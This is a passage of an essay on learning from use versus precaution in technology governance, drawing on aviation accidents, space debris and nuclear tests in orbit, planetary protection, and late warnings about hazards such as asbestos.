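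In 2025, an Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 241 people on board, and an airliner's collision with an army helicopter over Washington killed all 64 people on the airliner. Airlines carried roughly five billion passengers that year, so these two accidents alone amount to about one death per 16 million boardings. After the Washington collision, the safety board searched existing records from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of them, the distances were under 1,500 feet and 200 feet. Evidence of the danger had existed for years, but nobody with the power to close the helicopter route had acted on it.

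### The Comet: from accident to rule

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers looked for the cause. The engineers thought fire was the most likely explanation but could not be sure, so they made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

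Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The second wreck lay too deep to recover, but the navy raised much of the first. Meanwhile, government engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin, as happens on every flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The metal had failed from *fatigue*, the gradual cracking caused by repeated stress. A piece of wreckage from Elba showed the same kind of failure.

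De Havilland tested for fatigue before the Comet entered service, and its test cabin survived at least 16,000 simulated flights. But engineers had previously subjected that cabin to about twice the normal pressure, which inadvertently strengthened the metal around the windows. The aircraft that crashed had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The test gave false reassurance about a danger the company had foreseen.

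In 1956, American regulators allowed manufacturers to meet the fatigue rules with *fail-safe* designs, in which the rest of the structure can carry the load if one part breaks. A redesigned Comet began flying passengers in 1958. A gap in the fail-safe rule became apparent in 1977, when the tail of a Boeing 707 freighter failed near Lusaka, Zambia. Fatigue had broken a supposedly fail-safe structure, and inspectors had missed the cracks. From 1978, the FAA required manufacturers of new designs to assume that cracks would appear and to plan inspections to find them in time.

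Learning from use worked here, but slowly. The first crash led to the wrong repairs, and people found the real cause only after another 21 deaths. Learning the next lesson took more than twenty years. These delays were tolerable because only a few aircraft were flying and governments could ground them all within days.

### The 737 MAX: what people knew between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

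Several warnings preceded the first crash. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. By 2017 Boeing also knew that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had unwanted MCAS activation on another flight. That crew switched off the motor moving the tail and landed safely, but their report omitted some of the most important symptoms.

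Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency order that reminded pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS. In late November, pilots at American Airlines questioned Boeing executives about the software, and one executive answered that nobody had concluded it was the sole cause. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The congressional investigation that published this analysis in 2019 and 2020 blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak supervision.

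Boeing had not finished the software when the second aircraft crashed. The pilots switched off the motor as the order instructed, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand, and they apparently switched the motor back on. China grounded the model the next day. The United States waited until 13 March, after most other countries had acted.

A warning sign appeared in time, and the FAA recognised it well enough to estimate the number of future crashes. The third and fourth conditions for early warning were not met, because those in charge chose a weak interim measure and the real remedy came too late. Aviation had recorders, independent investigators and a century of practice, so its failure here is a reason to doubt that newer industries will respond well to their first warning.

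### What past data can predict

The law Congress passed in response to the 737 MAX crashes commissioned a series of studies on new hazards in aviation. One of these, the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), examines "transformative changes", which it defines as changes so new that current data and methods cannot predict their effect on safety. Examples include electric propulsion and aircraft piloted from the ground.

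Flight recorders log fuel and engine settings that do not apply to electric motors. Software is a harder problem because, instead of wearing out as a part does, it keeps following its instructions in situations where they are wrong. When MCAS received a false reading, for example, it did what Boeing had designed it to do. The committee concluded that some gaps in knowledge about a major change are "undetectable and inscrutable until they emerge later, with experience", even when everyone has followed good rules in good faith.

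That supports learning from use, but the committee also found that rules based on experience can make new experience harder to gain. In 2021, a company asked the FAA to let it carry commercial cargo in an aircraft controlled by an autopilot and an operator on the ground, with a safety pilot on board. The company said that collecting enough data on flights without paying customers would cost too much, and that the data might not represent normal operations. According to the National Academies, the FAA refused because it required the evidence before commercial flights could begin. Some companies have gone to other countries or worked with the military instead.

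Old rules can also delay safety improvements. In 2001, the FAA first certified a system that helps pilots see a runway in poor visibility. A rule letting pilots use it to land without special approval took effect only in 2018, because so many other rules assumed that a pilot would look out of the window.

The committee recommends more rules that set how well an aircraft must perform a function, rather than which equipment it must carry. Regulators already do this for navigation, where an aircraft may use any system that locates it accurately and reliably enough. The committee also wants companies to decide early which data to record, because changing flight software after certification is expensive. Both are sensible ways to make rules less likely to cause lock-in, but somebody still has to know which functions matter and what might go wrong with them.

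### Bombing: foreseen and briefly banned

Governments tried to ban bombing from the air before anyone had flown an aeroplane. Russia proposed the ban in 1898, and the International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899) prohibited dropping bombs or other projectiles from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature". The ban lasted five years, and it applied in a war only as long as every country fighting had accepted it.

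William Crozier, an American delegate, proposed the time limit because he thought nobody had enough experience of such weapons to prohibit them forever. He argued that bombs dropped from balloons were inaccurate and would hit civilians, but that a craft people could steer might hit military targets and shorten wars. This was a reasonable argument for a temporary rule, and people now make a similar one about AI. The ban lapsed on 4 September 1905, the same month that the Wrights fixed their machine's trouble in turns.

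At the next conference, in 1907, thirty countries voted to renew the ban, five voted against and nine abstained, according to the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign or did not ratify the new declaration. *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, attributes the great powers' reluctance to progress in flight since 1899. According to the Collingridge dilemma, control becomes harder once a technology is established, but in this case it became harder as soon as the technology looked useful, before it had killed anyone in war or many people depended on it.

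H. G. Wells described the danger of aerial bombing in his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), in which German airships bomb New York and a world war destroys civilisation. Wells saw that aircraft could wreck a city but not occupy it, so bombing might not end a war. He was wrong about the importance of airships and about how completely society would collapse. Orville Wright wrote in 1917 that he and Wilbur had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible. Wells predicted aviation's effect on war better than the Wrights did, but a government in 1908 could not easily have known whom to believe.

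The 1907 Hague conference added the words "by whatever means" to a rule against attacking undefended towns, but the rule gave little protection to cities with defences. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships began bombing British towns in 1915. On one night in March 1945, American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo. No treaty clearly prohibited treating a whole city as a single military target until 1977, and some countries, including the United States, have never ratified that treaty.

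### Disease: preparations for the infections people knew

Health officials realised by about 1930 that aircraft might carry yellow fever from Africa or South America to Asia, which was free of the disease but had mosquitoes that could spread it. Sea voyages had usually lasted long enough for infected passengers to fall ill on the way, but air passengers could arrive before they had symptoms. In 1931, American researchers reported live mosquitoes on aircraft reaching Miami. An international convention in 1933 set rules for keeping airports free of mosquitoes and inspecting or isolating passengers. Yellow fever has still not become established in Asia, though nobody can be sure that these measures are the reason.

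This was a precaution against a danger people understood. The convention listed particular diseases, and later international rules kept that approach for decades. In 2003, SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from one hotel in Hong Kong to several countries within days. In 2005, governments broadened the rules to cover any health emergency of international concern, including those caused by unknown diseases.

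The new rules did not stop COVID-19. In January 2020, the World Health Organization declared an emergency but advised against restricting travel. Matteo Chinazzi, Jessica Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus outbreak* that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already left. Cases reaching other countries fell by nearly 80% until mid-February. This gave governments some time, but they needed other measures to make use of it.

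Barnett and Reig Torra estimated that passengers catching COVID-19 on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022, far more than airliner crashes caused in that period. They left these deaths out of their main figures. The estimate excludes deaths among the much larger number of people whom passengers infected after landing, which nobody could trace to a particular flight.

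### Contrails: a harm that nobody could feel

Pilots noticed contrails during the First World War. Air forces were studying them by the Second World War because they revealed bombers to the enemy, and by the 1950s meteorologists could predict fairly well when they would form. Few people asked how contrails affected the climate. In the 1960s Walter Orr Roberts, an American atmospheric scientist, suggested that jets might be changing cloud cover, but nobody had the measurements to determine how much this mattered.

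The United Nations' climate panel published a full report on aviation in 1999. *The contribution of global aviation to anthropogenic climate forcing for 2000 to 2018* (David Lee, David Fahey and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much extra heat aviation was trapping in 2018. Contrails and the clouds they form accounted for about 57 milliwatts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 34 for all the carbon dioxide that aircraft had emitted up to then. The contrail figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 98, so scientists are still unsure which is the larger problem.

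Since 2025, about sixty years after Roberts's suggestion, the European Union has required airlines only to monitor these effects on flights within Europe. Reducing contrails may be fairly cheap. In a 2023 trial on 70 flights, Google and American Airlines used forecasts to help pilots avoid the cold, humid air where lasting contrails form, and reduced contrails by 54%. The flights that changed altitude burned about 2% more fuel.

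Contrails disappear within hours or days, so most of their warming effect would end soon after airlines stopped making them. The only lasting harm from the long delay in noticing this effect is whatever the warming has already caused. Carbon dioxide from the same engines stays in the air for centuries, so a similar delay in noticing its effects would be much harder to make up for.

### Why crashes taught so much

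Crashes were frequent enough for investigators to compare them. Each killed a limited number of people, so pilots, engineers and regulators survived to change the next aircraft. Crashes were also visible, and Stoop points out that airlines could go out of business without public confidence, which gave them a reason to support investigations. Investigators could usually trace a crash to a cause if they recovered enough of the wreckage.

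Contrails formed more often than planes crashed, but nobody could see the warming they caused or attribute a hot day to a particular flight. Pandemics were visible but rare, and they could spread worldwide before anyone understood them. An airline often never learned that it had carried an infected passenger, and it had no equivalent of wreckage to examine. Crash investigations also made both problems somewhat worse, because safer flying attracted more passengers and led to more flights.

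Bombing was different because the harm was visible, easy to attribute and intended. An attacker has reason to repeat a successful raid, while everyone involved in a crash wants to prevent another. Air forces did learn from use, by photographing the cities they had bombed, working out which mixtures of explosives and incendiaries had burned the most buildings, and using those mixtures on the next city.

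## Space: a surprise, a warning acted on slowly, and rules made in advance

Investigators learned a lot from air crashes partly because they could study the wreckage on the ground. Wreckage in orbit stays there and endangers other spacecraft, sometimes for centuries. This gives people a strong reason to think ahead in space, and they often have. American scientists tried small nuclear explosions above the atmosphere before a large one, but the large one still surprised them. Decades before satellites began to collide, two NASA scientists worked out how collisions could fill orbits with debris, but governments responded slowly. Governments also made rules about orbital nuclear weapons and extraterrestrial microbes before either had hurt anyone.

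### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, had a yield of 1.4 megatons, roughly 90 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Foreign critics had warned that it would destroy the Van Allen belts, zones where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast-moving particles. According to Time magazine, American scientists including James Van Allen, who discovered the belts, expected little effect on them and thought any extra radiation would fade in a few days. President Kennedy joked about the worry in May 1962, telling reporters that Van Allen himself said the belt would be fine (Gutierrez 2021, *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space*).

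The explosion created a new radiation belt, by a process that Hess, a NASA physicist, describes in *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*. The fragments of split uranium atoms give off fast electrons, about six for each fission. Earth's magnetic field makes each electron circle tightly around a field line and bounce back and forth along it about once a second. The electrons also drift eastward around the planet in about an hour, so those from one explosion surround the Earth within hours.

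These electrons gradually ruined satellites' solar cells. In the densest part of the belt, about a billion electrons a second struck each square centimetre. The cells on Ariel, Britain's first satellite, could take about 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre before the power supply failed, a dose they would reach in less than three hours at that rate. A satellite that spent 2% of its time there would last about six days, and Ariel stopped transmitting after about a week. Two American satellites failed within about a month. Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, counts seven satellites lost within months. One of them, the communications satellite Telstar, went up the day after the test and received about 100 times the expected radiation dose. It lasted longer than Ariel because its solar cells were tougher.

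The critics had predicted the wrong harm. Hess found that the natural belt's protons had hardly changed, though nobody could check its electrons because those added by the bomb masked them. Van Allen's group therefore seems to have been mostly right about the question the critics had raised. But the added electrons endangered satellites, and the group's forecast about them was badly wrong. Parts of the new belt lasted at least ten years.

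### Why the small tests misled

The United States had already made artificial radiation belts. In 1958, in a series called Argus, it exploded three bombs of one or two kilotons above the South Atlantic to find out whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap their electrons. The field did trap them, and a satellite measured the result each time. Hess wrote that the 1962 belt's appearance was therefore no surprise. Its strength and duration did surprise people.

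Starfish Prime was roughly 800 times as powerful as an Argus bomb, which accounts for much of the difference in strength between their belts. The Starfish belt lasted longer mainly because of where its electrons were, since a large number of electrons can disappear as quickly as a small number. Hess reports that electrons on field lines crossing the equator at 1.3 Earth radii from the planet's centre survived for about a year on average, while those at 2.5 radii survived only a few days. The Argus electrons were at about 2 radii, where losses are fast for reasons nobody could explain when Hess wrote. Many of the Starfish electrons were much closer in. Anyone who extrapolated from Argus would have expected the new belt to fade quickly. This probably explains the forecast of "a few days", though Hess does not record how the forecasters arrived at it.

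The Argus tests also took place when there were only a handful of satellites to damage. By 1962 there were more, so a test that was harmless in 1958 might have done damage.

In Gans's models, a small trial has some chance of revealing a harm, and a larger trial has a better chance. Argus suggests that a trial's conditions can matter more than its size. A one-kiloton bomb at Starfish Prime's location would probably have revealed how long the electrons last there, while producing about a thousandth as many. But the testers would have had to suspect that location mattered, which they learned from Starfish Prime.

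The American government reacted quickly but only partly. The editors' notes to McCone (1962), *Memorandum for the Record*, show that Kennedy approved preparations for another high-altitude test the day after Starfish Prime, and that the government cancelled it within weeks to protect satellites. It still carried out four other high-altitude tests that autumn. The Soviet Union carried out three, each of which created another belt. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear of fallout was a larger motive than protecting satellites, but Gutierrez reports that the Americans had learned from Starfish Prime how to detect explosions in space, which made a ban there more realistic.

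All four conditions for early warning held in this case, and the response took about a year. The harm was obvious, only two governments could cause it, and the belt slowly cleared by itself. Hess calculated that larger explosions could make a belt more than 1,000 times as intense, closing large regions of space to astronauts for a long time. If the first big test had been one of those, no warning would have come before the disaster.

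### How collisions could multiply

In 1978, NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais published *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*, which described a danger that had not yet caused any accident. Objects in low orbit typically collide at about 10 km a second, fast enough to shatter two satellites into thousands of pieces, many of them large enough to destroy another satellite. Only drag from the thin upper atmosphere removes the pieces, and this takes months at low altitudes and centuries at high ones.

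A simplified version of the argument resembles the arithmetic of epidemics. Suppose a collision produces *F* dangerous fragments, each of which stays in orbit for *T* years and has a chance *p* each year of shattering another satellite or old rocket. Each collision then leads on average to

*R* = *F* × *p* × *T*

further collisions. If *R* is below 1, the debris from an accident eventually clears. If it is above 1, debris keeps multiplying even if nobody launches anything else, which people now call the *Kessler syndrome*.

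If *F* is 1,000, *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *T* is 50 years (all invented numbers), *R* is 0.5. Because *p* is proportional to the number of objects available to hit, four times as many satellites would raise *R* to 2. Debris would then grow by about 2% a year and double every 35 years. This growth is called a runaway, but it is slow enough that a satellite operator might not notice it for most of a career.

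In a passage quoted in *The Kessler Syndrome* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), Kessler recalled that the 1978 paper predicted such collisions would begin around 2000. The forecast was good, since the first confirmed accidental collision between catalogued objects came in 1996, when a fragment of an old rocket hit a French satellite. Kessler and Cour-Palais could reach their conclusion before any accident because they could count the objects and already understood the physics. Satellites were in use but collisions had not begun, so this was learning before use in the sense that mattered.

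### Thirty years of voluntary rules

Space agencies acted on the warning, but slowly. NASA held the first conference on debris in 1982 and issued guidelines for its own missions in 1995. In 1993, space agencies set up a joint committee, which published international guidelines in 2002, 24 years after the warning. The committee asked operators to avoid shedding debris, to prevent old craft from exploding, and to get satellites out of low orbit within 25 years of the end of their missions. Each country could decide whether to enforce the guidelines.

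In January 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile about 860 km up, creating more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. China belonged to the committee that had written the guidelines on debris. The United Nations endorsed similar voluntary guidelines later that year. In February 2009, a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, and a working American one, Iridium 33, collided at 11.6 km a second. The American operator could have moved its satellite but did not know it needed to. The accident led to a better guardrail, as the US military began checking for possible collisions involving any working satellite and warning its operator.

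*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) finds that fragments from these two events still make up much of the densest band of tracked debris, at about 800 km. Russia destroyed another satellite in 2021, forcing the crew of the International Space Station to shelter. The next year, the United States promised not to carry out destructive missile tests against satellites, and 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to do the same.

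An operator who leaves a dead satellite in orbit saves fuel and money, while the risk falls mostly on everyone else. Blame is also harder to assign than after an air crash. On 5 October 2026, a Soviet weather satellite launched in 1981 broke into tens of pieces at an altitude of about 855 km. It may have exploded, or something too small to track may have hit it. *Another satellite breakup raises concerns about space junk* (Whitt, 2026) quotes a debris expert who thinks nobody will ever know which happened.

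In 2022, American regulators cut the 25-year limit to five years for the satellites they license. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted a five-year limit for its own missions in 2023. That year, an American regulator fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a satellite in the wrong orbit, the first penalty of its kind.

### The state of orbit in 2026

In its annual survey, ESA (2026) found progress. Operators now steer more than 65% of old rocket stages to a controlled re-entry, up from about 10% ten years earlier. Of the satellites under a tonne that finished their missions since 2020, between 86% and 99% were in orbits low enough for drag to remove them within 25 years, mostly because companies fly large groups of satellites at low altitudes. Only 57% of heavier satellites will be gone in that time. ESA expects collisions among existing objects to increase the amount of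 debris even if all launches stop.

ESA also projects the long-term risk if current habits continue. In May, looking 200 years ahead, it put the risk at four times the level it considers a first target for sustainability. In a revised edition in September, it looked only 100 years ahead, yet ESA (2026) summarised the results as collisions "skyrocketing in a runaway effect" and a long-term outlook ten times worse than a year earlier. Both editions cover activity up to the end of 2025, so new activity in orbit can't explain the difference between them. The direction of the trend is much better established than its size.

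A better-known number is the *CRASH Clock* of Thiele and colleagues. It estimates how long it would take, on average, for two tracked objects in low orbit to come close enough for a possible collision if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. The estimate depends mainly on the rate of encounters, which increases with the square of the number of satellites. Their density for the busiest layer, near 550 km, implies about 3,600 satellites and a possible collision every 11 days without manoeuvring. Twice as many satellites would reduce the interval to less than three days.

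For the whole of low orbit, the clock stood at 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* reported an early estimate of 2.8 days for 2025, which Thiele and colleagues have since revised. If the average wait is τ days, the chance of at least one possible collision within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

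This gives 17% for a single day at the June 2025 value, and 33% at the value for May 2026.

The collisions are only "possible" because the calculation counts any two satellites passing within 10 metres, and some of those would miss. With distances of about half that, the clock reads 701 days for 2018 and 23 days for 2025. Both sets of distances give a roughly thirtyfold fall, so the decline is solid even though the number of days depends on the distance chosen. The clock also doesn't show when a cascade will begin. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to an oil spill, after which satellites would keep working at greater risk, and they say a cascade would take decades to centuries to develop.

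The clock does show how heavily people now depend on one guardrail, steering satellites to avoid collisions. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, or about one every 90 seconds. Steering has worked very well, and has let companies fill orbits that would otherwise be unusable. But a solar storm can interrupt it. During a storm in May 2024, the upper atmosphere swelled and nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit had to manoeuvre within three days, which made their positions hard to predict.

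Some of the harm may already be on its way. Kessler and Hugh Lewis calculated in 2025 that there are enough intact objects for runaway growth in debris at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km. This fits Liski and Salanié's model of delayed catastrophes well, because old launches may have crossed a threshold long before anyone sees the result. FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days* cites an analysis that found removing about 60 large objects a year could turn growth into decline, but no programme is close to that rate.

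Debris easily passed the first two tests for early warning. It did badly on the third because nobody had power over all the operators, and each government had reasons to let others act first. The delay has been survivable so far because debris has grown slowly, but it would not have been if the danger had doubled every few months.

### Metal from burning satellites

The usual way to prevent debris is to let old satellites fall and burn up. More than three intact satellites or rocket stages now re-enter the atmosphere on an average day. When they burn, much of their metal stays in the upper atmosphere as vapour and fine dust.

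Spacecraft had been burning up in the atmosphere for more than sixty years before many scientists studied how this affects the air. In 2023, Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid droplets they sampled in the stratosphere contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. José Ferreira and colleagues, whom DSHR's Blog quotes, estimated that satellites re-entering in 2022 raised the amount of aluminium entering the upper atmosphere to 29.5% above its natural level. Those satellites left about 17 tonnes of aluminium oxide, and planned satellite networks could raise that to 360 tonnes a year. The oxide may damage the ozone layer, though nobody has yet measured any damage.

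This is a higher-order effect of a guardrail. The faster operators bring satellites down, the more metal they put into the air. ESA also encourages designs that burn up more completely, so that fewer pieces hit people on the ground, but these designs will leave more of the metal at high altitude. Douglas and Wildavsky's warning that suppressing a risk can move it elsewhere applies here. The five-year rule may still be right, because debris at 800 km is well understood and lasts for centuries, while the metal dust would settle within years or decades if re-entries stopped.

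### A ban on bombs in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, made before any country had stationed a weapon of mass destruction in space, bans countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. The treaty does not cover ordinary weapons, or missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, so it did not forbid China's 2007 test.

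The great powers gave up little by accepting the 1967 ban on orbital bombs. A bomb in orbit is expensive to maintain, hard to control, and passes over its target only at certain times, while a missile in a silo can reach another continent in about half an hour. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons lapsed as aircraft began to look useful, but orbital bombs never looked useful enough for any country to abandon the 1967 ban openly. The Soviet Union did come close to breaking it with a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full orbit. The American defence secretary said in 1967 that testing this weapon without a warhead did not break the rules.

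As far as anyone knows, no country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit since. It is hard to tell how much credit the treaty deserves, because a rule against something nobody much wants to do will nearly always appear to work. Suppose someone in 1967 thought the treaty was equally likely to be effective or to make no difference, and that the chance of no orbital bombs was 90% without an effective treaty and 99% with one. Almost sixty years without such bombs should then raise that person's confidence that the treaty is effective from 50% to only about 52%.

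The ban may now face a harder test. In February 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that could be placed in orbit and used against satellites. Russia denied it, and in April vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty gives nobody a right to inspect satellites in orbit, so other countries cannot easily check the claim. Starfish Prime damaged seven satellites, but a similar explosion today could damage far more, since Starlink alone has more than 10,000.

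### Keeping microbes off other planets

In February 1958, four months after the first satellite, the US National Academy of Sciences urged scientists to plan missions so that microbes from Earth would not contaminate the Moon and planets. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was among those who had warned of this risk. If bacteria from a spacecraft spread on Mars, biologists might never be able to tell whether Mars had life of its own. An international scientific committee, COSPAR, soon took over setting standards, and the Outer Space Treaty made avoiding "harmful contamination" a legal duty. These precautions are called *planetary protection*.

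In the 1960s, COSPAR wanted the chance of contaminating a planet during its early exploration to be less than 1 in 1,000. To check whether a mission met such a target, engineers multiplied the number of microbes on board by the chance that one would survive the journey, escape from the spacecraft and grow. They could measure the number of microbes but could only guess at the chance of growth. If 30 spores reach the surface and each has a one in a million chance of growing, the risk is about 1 in 33,000. If each has a one in a thousand chance, it is about 3%. In 1984, COSPAR largely replaced these calculations with categories based on a mission's type and destination, which are cruder but do not depend on the unknown chance of growth.

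Sterilising spacecraft was a considerable burden. NASA baked parts of its early Ranger lunar probes to sterilise them. After the fifth failed in 1962, investigators suspected that the heat had made components unreliable, and NASA stopped baking its lunar craft. It used heat again on the two Viking landers that reached Mars in 1976, keeping each at about 112°C for more than a day. Engineers had to choose and test parts that could survive this.

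Nobody has found life from Earth on Mars, but few instruments sent there could have recognised it. The rules also depend on people disclosing what they launch. In 2019, a privately funded Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. An American foundation had put them on board without telling the mission's operators. The tardigrades almost certainly can't grow on the Moon, so the harm was slight, but a mission to Mars could also carry undisclosed organisms.

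### The Apollo quarantine

Scientists also considered the opposite danger, that astronauts might bring back something harmful. Few expected life on the Moon, but in the mid-1960s they could not rule it out. NASA spent tens of millions of dollars on a laboratory in Houston and other equipment to isolate the astronauts and the rocks. The Apollo 11 crew stayed in isolation until 21 days after leaving the Moon, while technicians exposed mice, quail, oysters, cockroaches and plants to lunar dust. Nothing fell ill from a lunar microbe, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971.

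In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023), the historian Dagomar Degroot examined NASA's records and found that the quarantine would probably not have contained a dangerous organism. Gloves and sealed cabinets in the laboratory cracked or leaked, and sterilising equipment flooded. Twenty-four workers came into contact with lunar material and had to join the quarantine. Officials knew about many of the weaknesses but assured the public that the system was sound.

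The worst gap in the quarantine came before the astronauts reached the laboratory. NASA had considered lifting the capsule onto a ship with the crew still sealed inside. It decided instead to let them out at sea, because the capsule was hot, the men might be seasick and a crane could drop them. A diver opened the hatch and passed in protective suits. Michael Collins, who flew on Apollo 11, later pointed out that any lunar germs in the cabin would have escaped then. Officials could picture an astronaut drowning much more easily than an epidemic from the Moon, and they relaxed the quarantine whenever the two risks conflicted.

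The quarantine's length was also a weakness. Twenty-one days would reveal an infection that acts as quickly as influenza, but could miss one like leprosy, which usually takes years to produce symptoms. The tests on mice and plants had the same limitation.

An unreliable quarantine can still be worth having. Suppose the chance of a dangerous lunar microbe was 1 in a million, and that it would have killed 100 million people. The expected loss would be 100 lives, so a quarantine that failed nine times out of ten would save ten lives on average. That reasoning holds only if the flights would have gone ahead anyway. If officials or the public accepted the risk because they believed the quarantine was reliable, the quarantine may have made them less safe.

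The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so the absence of an epidemic doesn't show whether the quarantine worked. The cracked gloves are much better evidence of how well it contained material. Engineers can get more evidence of that kind by releasing harmless bacteria inside a laboratory and looking for them outside.

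## Comparisons of many technologies: missed warnings, false alarms and forecasts

Aviation and space are only two fields, and anyone arguing about precaution can usually find another that better supports their view. Comparing many technologies at once should make it harder to pick a convenient example. Researchers have compiled collections of ignored dangers, false alarms and old predictions about technology. These collections are useful, but their results depend heavily on which cases the researchers included and how strictly they judged them.

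### How the European Environment Agency chose its cases

The European Environment Agency commissioned 14 case studies for its 2001 volume and asked their authors when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what later decision-makers can learn. The authors found the question about costs hardest, partly because most were technical experts rather than economists. The volume is therefore better evidence about how long officials took to act than about whether the benefits of acting sooner would have outweighed the costs.

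The 2013 volume added 20 studies, on subjects such as leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and tobacco smoke. The European Environment Agency chose topics with advice from its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in environmental and workplace health. It gave authors seven set questions and sent their chapters to outside reviewers. It approached only people who had already studied their case extensively. They knew the facts well, but someone who has spent years on a hazard may be quick to conclude that officials should have listened sooner.

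Some delays lasted decades. Public-health experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but drivers could still buy it somewhere in the world until 2021. Animal tests in 1937 suggested that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, were harmful, about forty years before the United States banned their manufacture.

The agency mostly chose cases in which people missed warnings, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. They are much better evidence of how responses fail, and the history of asbestos illustrates several ways this happens.

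### Asbestos: a century from first report to ban

Large-scale mining of asbestos, a group of fire-resistant fibrous minerals, began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen jagged, glass-like particles. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody checked this. Murray told a government inquiry about the man in 1906, adding that factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

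In 1917, British officials looked into asbestos again and found too little evidence to act. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain began a proper study only in 1928, after several doctors had published cases. It covered 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more and in none of those who had done so for less than four. These figures were probably too low, since people too ill to work had already left. In 1931, Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered parts of manufacturing but not the people who installed the products, and officials brought only two prosecutions in 37 years.

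In *Too little, too late*, the historian Bartrip (1998) thinks the earliest warnings of asbestos disease look clear only in hindsight. The factory inspectors' 536-page report for 1899 had less than six lines on asbestos, and an 891-page textbook on dangerous trades mentioned it once. The British industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921, and doctors could easily mistake asbestosis for tuberculosis. Bartrip finds no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s. The objection is fair, and it applies to any history that starts from a known disaster and looks back for the first person who noticed. To judge the officials who read Deane's report, we would need to know how many of the other hazards in the inspectors' reports turned out to be false alarms.

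But even if Bartrip is right, hindsight explains only the first thirty years, and Britain took almost seventy more to ban asbestos. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had asked for the study, but its directors tried to suppress it. In 1960, researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. Some had played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer appeared about 40 years later on average.

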